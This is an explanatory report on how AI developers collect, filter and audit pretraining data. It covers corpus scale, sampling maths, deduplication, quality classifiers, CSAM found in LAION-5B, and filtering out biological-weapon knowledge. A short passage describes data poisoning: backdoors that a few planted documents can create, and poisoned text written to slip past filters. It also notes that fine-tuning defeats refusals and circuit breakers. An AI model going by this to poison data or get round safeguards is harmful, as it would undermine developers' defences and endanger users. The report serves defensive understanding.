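# Training AI models on user data and scraped web data: the risks and responsible deployment

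## Where training data come from and why people cannot check them all

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training data, which can include text, code, images, audio and video. During training, a computer processes this data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. Developers copy most of their text automatically from websites, and material gathered this way is called scraped data. Increasingly, they also add user data, which is what people type, upload, post or rate while using a company's product. The resulting collections are far too large for anyone to read, so private, illegal, false or planted material can reach the model unnoticed. Developers therefore have to decide how to test, release and monitor models whose training data nobody has fully checked.

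### The two stages of training

Training a language model begins with pre-training on a corpus, a very large and general collection of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from the tokens before it. A token is the unit of text the model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. Developers can use almost any writing they find, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer and nobody has to label anything. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which documents a large open corpus of web text from the company Hugging Face, reports that most pre-training runs make only one or a few passes over the corpus.

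After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, which uses chosen examples or feedback, turns it into an assistant. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes an influential version from 2022, in which developers trained the model on demonstrations of good answers and then on human judgements of its own outputs. Developers have since added more stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The company then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

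Scraped data enter mainly in pre-training. User data can enter in pre-training or post-training. A company can add conversations to the pre-training corpus, while ratings are more useful in post-training, where they indicate which answers people preferred. The boundary between the stages is not sharp. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, with instruction-style examples mixed into the later part of pre-training. The stage still matters for risk, since a web page in pre-training is one document among perhaps billions, whereas a post-training example belongs to a much smaller set that shapes how the assistant treats every user.

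### What developers collect, and why

For web pages, many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has published snapshots of websites since 2007. By mid-2024 it had released 100 snapshots, totaling petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Common Crawl is broad and spares developers the considerable expense of running their own scraper, though the largest companies run one anyway. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists both Common Crawl and pages collected by the company's own crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with pages collected by Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot.

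Developers collect code from public repositories such as GitHub because a model trained without code would have much more trouble writing it, according to GenLaw, a group that studies generative AI and the law. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of one recent model combined openly licensed source files with web pages containing code from Common Crawl. People also host blogs on GitHub, so developers collect personal stories along with the software.

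Books, scientific papers and reports supply long stretches of connected text. DeepSeek-AI particularly emphasized long documents of this kind, and Anthropic states that part of its corpus comes from physical texts it acquired. Wikipedia has curated articles on many subjects but no conversation, so a developer who wants fluent dialogue may add video subtitles, forum threads or social media posts. Licensed archives offer material that a crawler cannot reach. OpenAI says its partnerships may include access to non-public archives and their metadata, and that it does not pursue partnerships solely to get data that are already public.

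Chat logs record what people ask for. Depending on a user's settings, OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions. Anthropic may also use conversations that users report through its thumbs and feedback buttons. QuillBot, a smaller developer, says it wants such signals because they teach its AI which outputs users like most.

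Some data are created specifically for training. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work, and it used its earlier models, including GPT-5.6, to generate synthetic data, particularly where specialized material is scarce. Synthetic text still has some of the problems of scraped text, because the models that generate it learned from scraped text.

Outsiders usually know how big a training corpus is but very little about what is in it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for corpus size, but only three met the criterion for subject matter and two the criterion for language. Fourteen of the 41 came from developers who also released their training code and data resources, and only three of those 14 adequately documented the mix of subjects. Türkoğlu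 sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and found only one that disclosed all three of the data mixture, the token count and the computing power. Both studies first used language models to read the documents, but Islam and Zaman's count is more reliable because they then verified every entry by hand.

### How long it would take to read a corpus

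Developers have the files, but they cannot read them all either. FineWeb, the corpus that Penedo and colleagues built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, contains 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 375,000 years to read it once.

Several recent models have corpora of this size or larger. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-AI reports more than 32 trillion for DeepSeek-V4. By the same calculation, reading the DeepSeek-V4 corpus would take 800,000 person-years, or 80 years for 10,000 full-time readers.

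| Source | Tokens (trillions) | Person-years for one reading |
|---|---|---|
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | 8.2 | 205,000 |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 10.6 | 265,000 |
| Penedo and colleagues (FineWeb) | 15 | 375,000 |
| The Kimi Team | 15.5 | 388,000 |
| DeepSeek-AI | 32 | 800,000 |

These figures are rough. Three quarters of a word per token is an average for English, and large parts of these corpora are code, mathematics or other languages. Developers also cut text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens by its developers' own method and more than 15 trillion by any of the methods they compared it with. But even if the estimate for DeepSeek-V4 were double the true figure, human review would still take 400,000 person-years.

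The amount of text also keeps growing. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens. Reading the additional 3.5 trillion alone would take about 88,000 people a year. OpenAI also reports more than a million hours of audio and over a million hours of video for GPT-6 Astra. Listening to the audio alone would take at least 500 person-years.

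Even if people could read all the data, reading would not be enough to check it. A reviewer who finds a phone number on a web page often cannot tell whether its owner put it there without knowing where the page came from, and developers often don't know. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes a practice of bundling data from many places without tracking the original sources, the creators' intentions or the licenses. Reviewers would also disagree with each other. GenLaw uses the example of "toxic" content, which a developer can easily decide to remove but will find hard to define.

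### What people do instead

People check a small part of the data themselves and use software to apply their judgement to the rest. They inspect samples, as Penedo and colleagues did to compare programs for extracting text from web pages. They also write rules, such as those the developers of A.X K2 maintain to replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. The developers review these rules for false positives, which are harmless strings caught by mistake.

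People can also label examples for a classifier, a program that learns from scored documents how to sort new ones, but language models now do some of this labeling. To select educational pages from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 randomly sampled pages from 0 to 5. They trained a classifier on 410,000 of those pages and tested it on the other 50,000, so they judged its accuracy by a language model's scores. People wrote the scoring instructions and chose the minimum score for keeping a page.

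Developers can also judge data by their effects instead of reading them. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models on different versions of the corpus and compared their scores on tests of common sense, reasoning and academic knowledge. This is a sensible way to find text that makes a model more capable, but it is unlikely to reveal a leaked home address, which would hardly change the scores.

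### What a sample can miss

Samples work well for common faults. If one document in a hundred is spam, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 pieces of spam, and an inspector will notice. Rare faults are another matter. Suppose that a corpus of one billion documents includes 250 bad ones, roughly the number that researchers have needed to plant a hidden behavior in a model. The chance that a randomly drawn document is bad is 250 in a billion, and the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

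1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0025,

or about one in 400. For an even chance of drawing a single bad document, the inspectors would need a sample of about 2.8 million. For a 95 percent chance they would need about 12 million, and if the average document ran to 500 words, reading those would take 200 person-years. They would then still have to recognize the bad document when they saw it.

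A clean sample can also leave many bad documents undetected. If an inspector finds nothing bad in 10,000 random documents, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that bad documents make up less than about three in 10,000 of the corpus. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain about 300,000 of them.

Instead of checking a random sample, people can use software to search an entire corpus for a known phone number or a known illegal image. Such searches are well worth running, but somebody has to know what to look for.

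### Four kinds of harm

Material that gets past these checks can cause harm in four ways, and a measure that reduces one may have no effect on another.

A model may disclose private or protected text through memorization, in which training encodes specific text in the model's weights, and extraction, in which someone gets the model to output that text word for word or nearly so. GenLaw notes that models have generated passages from copyrighted books, people's contact information and API keys, which work much like passwords for software services. QuillBot's *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information* acknowledges that the company's public text and user data may contain such information because the datasets are so large, although software pseudonymizes certain fields before training.

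A model can also pick up harmful capabilities or conduct without repeating any particular document. Longpre and colleagues point to models that generate intimate images of people without their consent and models that spread bias. The cause may be a pattern across many pages, none of them objectionable alone. When Penedo and colleagues examined FineWeb for bias, they found words such as "man" and "christian" overrepresented, though the biases they measured across gender, religion and age were not strong. But if developers delete all toxic text from the training data, the model may do badly when a user asks it to summarize an article that contains some.

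In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Poisoned text can be harder to filter out than accidental faults because an attacker can study the filters and write text that passes them. An attacker also has good reason to plant only a few documents, which random samples are likely to miss.

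Taking people's data can wrong them even if the model never repeats their words. Longpre and colleagues report that artists and writers demand compensation, control and credit, and note that companies use creators' work to train models that can produce competing works. An author whose page is public has not necessarily agreed to its use in training. For example, anyone can read the fan fiction on the website Archive of Our Own, but its authors keep their copyright.

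A single dataset can involve several of these harms. LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl, was among the most widely used datasets for training image generators until reports that it contained thousands of child sexual abuse images led to its removal from Hugging Face. A model trained on such images might learn to produce similar ones, and developers can test for that. Copying and sharing the images also further wronged the children in them, and tests of the model's output cannot detect that harm.

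## Automated filtering and what it leaves in

Developers turn raw web pages into a training corpus with a curation pipeline, a series of automatic steps that each discard or alter some of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the non-profit Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its language models of the same name, documents one such pipeline in unusual detail. The web portion of the training corpus, Dolma 3, began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. About 3.15 billion of them, or one in 80, contributed text to the final training mix.

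A hypothetical page that a running club posted in 2019 illustrates what the filtering steps can catch. It contains a race report, the organizer's home address and mobile number, and dangerous advice to drink as much water as possible before a marathon. The page is well written and its web address is ordinary.

| Step | What the software checks | Documents removed (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| URL blocklist | Banned words in the web address | 2.3 |
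| Length rules | Very short or very long text | 103.4 |
| Symbol rules | Too few letters and digits | 56.5 |
| Repetition rules | Text repeated within the page | 32.1 |
| Line rules | Stock phrases and lines of numbers | 7.1 |
| English filter | Probability that the text is English | 6.2 |
| Sentence rules | Capitalized words and suspect patterns | 9.3 |
| Exact deduplication | Identical text elsewhere | 25.9 |
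| Near-duplicate removal | Almost identical text elsewhere | 3.0 |
| Final selection | Topic and quality score | 6.5 |

These figures are approximate. The removals add up to about three billion more than the overall drop in documents.

### Extracting the text and applying simple rules

A crawler saves the club's page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. An extraction program then has to separate the article from the menus, advertisements and scripts around it, and may keep a menu or lose part of the article. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced readers' comments on real crawled pages with test text. The extraction program used for Dolma 3 kept about 72 percent of the test text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection, says that open-source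 extraction programs often corrupt or drop mathematics and code. Reflection therefore wrote its own.

Next, the URL blocklist removes pages whose address contains a banned word or part of a word, mostly to get rid of spam and pornography. It can remove a harmless page about sex education, and it leaves in harmful text at an ordinary address. The club's page passes because its address contains none of the banned terms.

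The next rules filter text by its form. They remove pages that are very short, very long, full of symbols or highly repetitive, and they delete lines containing phrases such as "items in cart". A later rule removes any page with fewer than five sentences, or with at least 20 percent of its sentences matching suspect patterns. Such rules are very cheap to run. The Allen Institute spent about $11,300 on computing for this whole stage, processing more than 20 million documents per dollar.

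The rules work well on shopping carts and keyword spam, but they can do badly on technical writing, where symbols and repeated lines are normal. Reflection applied a widely used set of these rules, at the usual thresholds, to the web pages on science, code and mathematics that it had already selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each field, about 1.8 trillion in total. The figure depends on Reflection's view of which pages are worth keeping, but even if only half of that text was worth keeping, the rules would still have discarded a great deal of useful text.

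Dolma 3 is an English corpus, so a small classifier then estimates the probability that each page is in English and discards pages that score below 0.65. This step removed only 2.4 percent of the original pool, partly because cheaper rules had already removed most of the documents. The classifier is likely to err on pages that mix languages. GenLaw gives the example of an English sentence that describes a walk and consists mostly of Italian place names.

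### Removing copies

Common Crawl visits many sites repeatedly, and sites copy from each other, so the same text can appear many times. To find exact copies, the software computes a short string of digits, called a hash, from the full text of each document. Documents with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so the software keeps only one. This removed 67 percent of the documents that remained after the earlier rules.

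Changing a single character changes the hash, so exact matching misses a copy with a new header. Suppose that a local news site reposts the club's race report under its own banner. A method called MinHash can find the match by breaking each page into short overlapping sequences of words. If A is the set of sequences on one page and B the set on the other, their similarity is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear on either page:

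J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the club's page has 400 distinct sequences, the copy has 440 and they share 390, then 450 appear on at least one page and the similarity, J, is 390/450, or about 0.87. Comparing every pair of pages this way would take far too long. MinHash therefore gives each page a short signature, and the chance that two signatures agree at any one position equals J. The software compares pages in full only when their signatures are similar.

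For Dolma 3, this step removed 23 percent of the remaining documents. It probably missed many more near-copies, because the institute divided the corpus into 32 groups and searched for matches only within each group. If the software assigned pages to groups at random, two near-copies would have a one in 32 chance of being in the same group. A final pass looked for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, and cut 14 percent of the text while keeping at least one copy of each passage.

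Deduplication makes training more efficient and reduces memorization. But it still keeps one copy of each duplicated text, including any personal details in it, such as an organizer's phone number. It also discards the number of copies, which can be useful information. *Olmo 3* cites earlier research in which pages with more copies tended to be slightly better.

### What a quality score measures

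A classifier then gives every remaining page a quality score. *Olmo 3* uses fastText, a simple program that classifies a text by its words and short phrases and largely ignores how they fit together. The institute trained it to distinguish good examples from bad ones. The good examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, which consists of synthetic data for training assistants; ELI5, in which Reddit users answer questions in plain language; UltraChat, a set of generated conversations; and WildChat, a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text.

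A high score therefore means that a page resembles a chatbot conversation or a helpful forum answer more than the average web page, not that it is true, lawful or safe. The running club's paragraph on drinking water could even raise the page's score, since it gives clear advice in plain English. A leaked medical letter in good prose could also score well, while an accurate eyewitness account with poor spelling might score badly. GenLaw observes that developers who ask for "clean" data usually mean data that produce a good model.

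*Olmo 3* samples pages by topic and quality instead of applying one cutoff to the whole corpus. Another classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics, and the software ranks those within each topic and divides them into 20 quality tiers. The institute then chose how much to take from each of the resulting 480 groups, repeating some of the best pages and leaving out many of the worst. It chose the balance of topics by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing their test scores. One of the 24 topics is adult content, although the URL blocklist was meant to remove it several steps earlier.

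Graf and colleagues provide some evidence that these filters respond little to what a page claims. They ran pages with reader comments through Dolma 3's rules, language filter and quality threshold. The pages survived 7.2 percent of the time with their original comments and 5.5 percent of the time with the researchers' planted text. They concluded that the planted text had no significant effect on extraction or quality filtering.

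Quality classifiers also differ in which pages they rate as good. Reflection tested two popular ones on a small set of pages its staff had labeled good or bad by hand. It reported each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The classifier from DCLM, an open data project whose filtering methods *Olmo 3* largely follows, scored 0.65. The one that Penedo and colleagues trained to find educational pages scored 0.52.

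Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. The comparison favors Reflection because it chose the pages to expose known weaknesses, such as the treatment of well-written pages on taboo subjects. The classifiers were also built for different purposes, since finding educational pages is not the same as finding good ones. Even so, an AUC of 0.52 shows that a popular classifier can be useful for one purpose and nearly worthless for another.

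### Removing personal data

*Olmo 3* does not list a step for handling personal data in web pages. If the club's page is in the final selection, the organizer's address and phone number go into the corpus with it.

The institute did remove personal data from its PDFs, a separate collection made up mainly of academic documents. It found that software has to consider the type of document. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a person's name and employer, but the paper's author meant to publish them. The institute therefore considered whether each type of document is normally meant for the public. It used Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, to check the first page of each PDF for sensitive information, and a smaller version to identify the document type from the first 5,000 characters. Rules based on the two results then removed 4.9 percent of about 156 million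 PDFs, or between seven and eight million.

This is a much better test than searching for anything that looks like a phone number, though it can miss an identity number on page 12. It also takes a lot of compute, and Dolma 3 had about 62 times as many web documents as PDFs after deduplication.

The institute's *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier version of the corpus, which used regular expressions to find personal information in its web text because running a model over that much text was impractical. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. The developers removed documents with many matches, which made up only 0.001 percent of the total. Patterns work well for email addresses, which have a fixed form, but they cannot distinguish a company's helpline from a private mobile number, and they miss sentences such as "my sister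 lives above the bakery on Mill Street."

### What error rates mean for a billion documents

Developers can also train a classifier to find harmful text directly. Suppose they run one over a billion documents, of which 0.1 percent, or one million, are harmful. The classifier catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
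| Removed | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |

The classifier leaves 50,000 harmful documents in the corpus and discards about ten million harmless ones. The share of removed documents that are actually harmful is

950,000 / (950,000 + 9,990,000) ≈ 0.087,

or fewer than one in 11. This happens because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so a small error rate among the harmless documents produces more removals than a high success rate among the harmful ones.

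People reviewing everything that the classifier removed could restore the harmless documents, but they would not see the 50,000 harmful ones it missed. At one minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, the review would take about 91 person-years, which a large company could afford.

The developers could instead make the classifier stricter. If it caught 99 percent of harmful documents but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, it would leave 10,000 harmful documents and discard about 50 million harmless ones. Or they could run a second classifier with the original error rates over the documents that the first one kept. If the two made mistakes independently, only 2,500 harmful documents would remain, and the second classifier would discard another 9.9 million harmless ones. But classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so a page that gives harmful advice in a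 calm and polite style may well get past both.

The developers also have to measure their classifier's performance to know that it catches 95 percent. A random sample of 10,000 documents from this corpus would contain only about ten harmful ones. If the classifier caught nine of them, its true rate could easily be 70 percent or 99 percent. To get a useful estimate, the developers need to deliberately collect more harmful examples and correct for the oversampling.

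### What auditors found in finished datasets

Auditors can examine a dataset in detail once its developers release it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). LAION-5B consists of links and captions, so users have to download the images from the original websites. Thiel started with entries that LAION's software had scored as very likely to be unsafe. He then used PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and searched for more images that resembled the matches. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them.

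The confirmed number is a minimum, because PhotoDNA recognizes only images already on a list and Thiel could not check links that had stopped working. LAION, the non-profit group behind the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its links and image fingerprints with lists from child protection organizations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford's partners had confirmed, and kept about 5.5 billion. The new version does not affect copies of the old one that people had already downloaded, or models already trained on it.

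Abeba Birhane and colleagues had already found pornography and racist stereotypes in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), they ran a hate speech classifier over image captions from LAION-400M and from the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12 percent higher in the larger dataset. Their classifier makes mistakes too, so the comparison is more reliable than either rate alone. They also found that filtering only on the images left in harmful captions.

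*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, for personal information. The auditors downloaded a random 0.1 percent of it in April 2025, two years after its release, to estimate totals for the whole. According to a July 2025 article by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, the auditors found images of passports, credit cards and birth certificates, along with more than 800 job applications that they could match to real people. At the same rate, the whole dataset would contain around 800,000 such applications. CommonPool's developers had tried to protect privacy by using software to blur faces, but the auditors estimated that it missed about 102 million, which shows how much a fairly good filter can still miss in a dataset this large.

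Filters can also remove the wrong things. Google built the text corpus C4 from Common Crawl in 2019 and left out every page containing a word from a public list of obscene words. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reconstructed the excluded pages for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and sorted a sample of 100,000 by subject. Only about 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

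Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate the dialect of each page, and found that the blocklist had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White American English. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that contained the word "gay" and found that 36 percent were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge's colleagues at the Allen Institute have since released a version of C4 without the blocklist, so other developers can choose their own filter.

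The problem extends beyond one crude list. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models, sorts their methods for removing harmful text into eight types and tests the effects. The methods reduced harmful content but also left groups vulnerable to discrimination less well represented in the data. A developer who reports only how much harmful text a filter removed therefore leaves out an important effect on these groups.

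### What a 2026 developer measures

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how advanced automated filtering has become. Reflection began with 245 billion web pages and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion. It then sorted these pages by subject so it could apply different rules to mathematics, code, science and general English. Removing near-copies cut the general English text from about 101 trillion tokens to 47 trillion, the rules cut it to 15 trillion, and the quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion.

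Reflection chose its quality classifier mainly by its effect on training. It trained small models on text ranked by different classifiers and measured how much computing power each model needed to predict ordinary web text equally well. By this measure, Reflection's classifier made training 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's did. Like Penedo and colleagues' small-model tests, this comparison does not measure how much private or dangerous text remains.

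The software that converts Reflection's scanned documents to text sometimes repeats the same words over and over, so the company built a detector for this fault. Because the fault is rare, the company included extra suspicious pages in its test set, then weighted the results to represent the whole corpus. The detector caught 92 percent of faulty pages and wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of clean ones. Another detector, for blank or badly faded pages, caught 96.5 percent, with the same rate of false alarms.

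Reflection also says that it filtered out pornographic and similar content and removed sensitive personal data from the whole pretraining corpus. It reports how often it mistakes a clean page for a blank one but gives no error rates for these filters, so readers can't tell how often it leaves someone's identity number in the data. Reflection did test the finished model on child safety and other harms, but a model that refuses a harmful request may still have learned from harmful text.

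Reflection could estimate the missing error rates with the method it used for repeated text. People would have to label a set of pages for personal data and harmful content, including extra pages from risky sources such as forums and leaked documents. This would be slower and more unpleasant than labeling blank pages, and the law limits what anyone can do with some of the worst material. But the cost would be small for a company that trained its model on thousands of specialized processors. Reflection plans to detect individual harms in its future data filtering, and could publish an error rate for each.

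## What stricter data selection gains and costs

Ordinary filters select mainly for quality, so a clear, accurate account of how to grow a dangerous virus could easily pass. Developers who want more control over what a model learns can remove text about a hazardous subject, remove toxic text, or train only on text they have permission to use. These policies affect the finished model very differently, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

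### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a user who gets around the refusal can still reach it. This is particularly easy with an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether keeping dangerous text out of the pre-training data works better.

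The researchers targeted knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The test comes with a set of scientific papers on the same subjects, which the researchers used to build a two-stage filter.

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers and then checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the remaining terms, and about 92 percent of the pre-training documents passed without further checks.

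On a test set of labeled documents, the blocklist caught 98 percent of those with the unwanted knowledge, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged had any. So in the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 examples checks the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the corpus. Building the filter and running both stages over the whole corpus would add less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

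The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Each model processed 500 billion tokens of web text in the first phase and 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions in the second. They left one model's data unfiltered. For the "strong filter" model, they discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4 percent in the first phase and 9.4 percent in the second. For the "weak filter" model, they used the blocklist alone in the first phase, then added the classifier in the second and removed only 5 percent of documents.

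WMDP-Bio needed some revision before it could measure what a model doesn't know, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a version that hides the options from the model and compares the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

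| Test (percent correct) | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, options shown | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Biological threats, options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options shown, the weak-filter model still scored nine points above chance, half the unfiltered model's margin of 18. Some of that may come from test-taking tricks that the repair didn't remove, but it would be wrong to say the model had no knowledge of the subject.

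General performance hardly declined, even though the blocklist removed a lot of harmless biology material. The weak-filter model had a higher average score, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. This is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

The researchers then tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the biology papers for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. According to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, every model's score rose, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. That protection collapsed after a little fine-tuning,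 even on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with weapons. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

This resistance has limits because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But the papers in those datasets came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Filtering therefore protects best against attackers who don't know which papers to collect.

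Filtering protects much less when someone supplies the information in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

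O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers limited help in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could find the text directly. This is true of simple facts, but less true of a difficult paper that a novice could find but not understand. A company that keeps its weights private could also use this weakness by training one filtered model for everyone and giving trusted biologists access to a database of the papers removed from the training data.

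The team also tried training models on false biology, hoping it would make the real facts harder to learn. Claude rewrote the papers with wrong names and numbers. Training on these versions did not clearly work better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary in these papers helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

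### Anthropic's experiment, and what other companies disclose

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing:

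(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

The calculation is reasonable, but the model would have had little of this knowledge even without the filter, so the result is weak evidence about how well the same filter would work on a far more capable model. The researchers also did not test whether fine-tuning or prompting could restore the knowledge the filter removed.

Their comparison of classifiers may be more useful to other developers. They had no labeled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless examples. They scored each classifier by its F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried combining the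 two in a two-step filter.

The combination did worse than the small classifier alone. A model trained on the data it filtered even scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples. Developers should train at least a small model on the filtered data before they trust a classifier's score, much as Penedo and colleagues did when they compared filters for quality.

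Other companies say little about whether they do any of this. In the model card for its 2025 open-weight models, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. EleutherAI complains that no developer reporting such filtering had described how it filtered, how much it removed or how the filtering affected the model. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright. Companies could still publish before-and-after test scores despite these concerns.

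### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing a whole document can discard useful text. An article on indoor farming may mention *E. coli* once, and a long memoir may contain one detailed paragraph about a disease, but a document filter has to keep or discard each of them entirely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens and left the rest of the document in place.

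The models in the study were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the experiments used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. The experiments tested two methods. In loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, the software also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original.

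To train a classifier for this task, they needed examples with a label on each token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. This let them label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word. Running the autoencoder on the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a classifier that needed much less.

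Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after filtering medical content from the training data, removing either individual tokens or whole documents. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

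The models could still produce medical words but rarely used them correctly. One wrote, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria." This would be a serious fault in a public assistant because people with harmless questions would get confident nonsense, so the model also has to learn to decline to answer.

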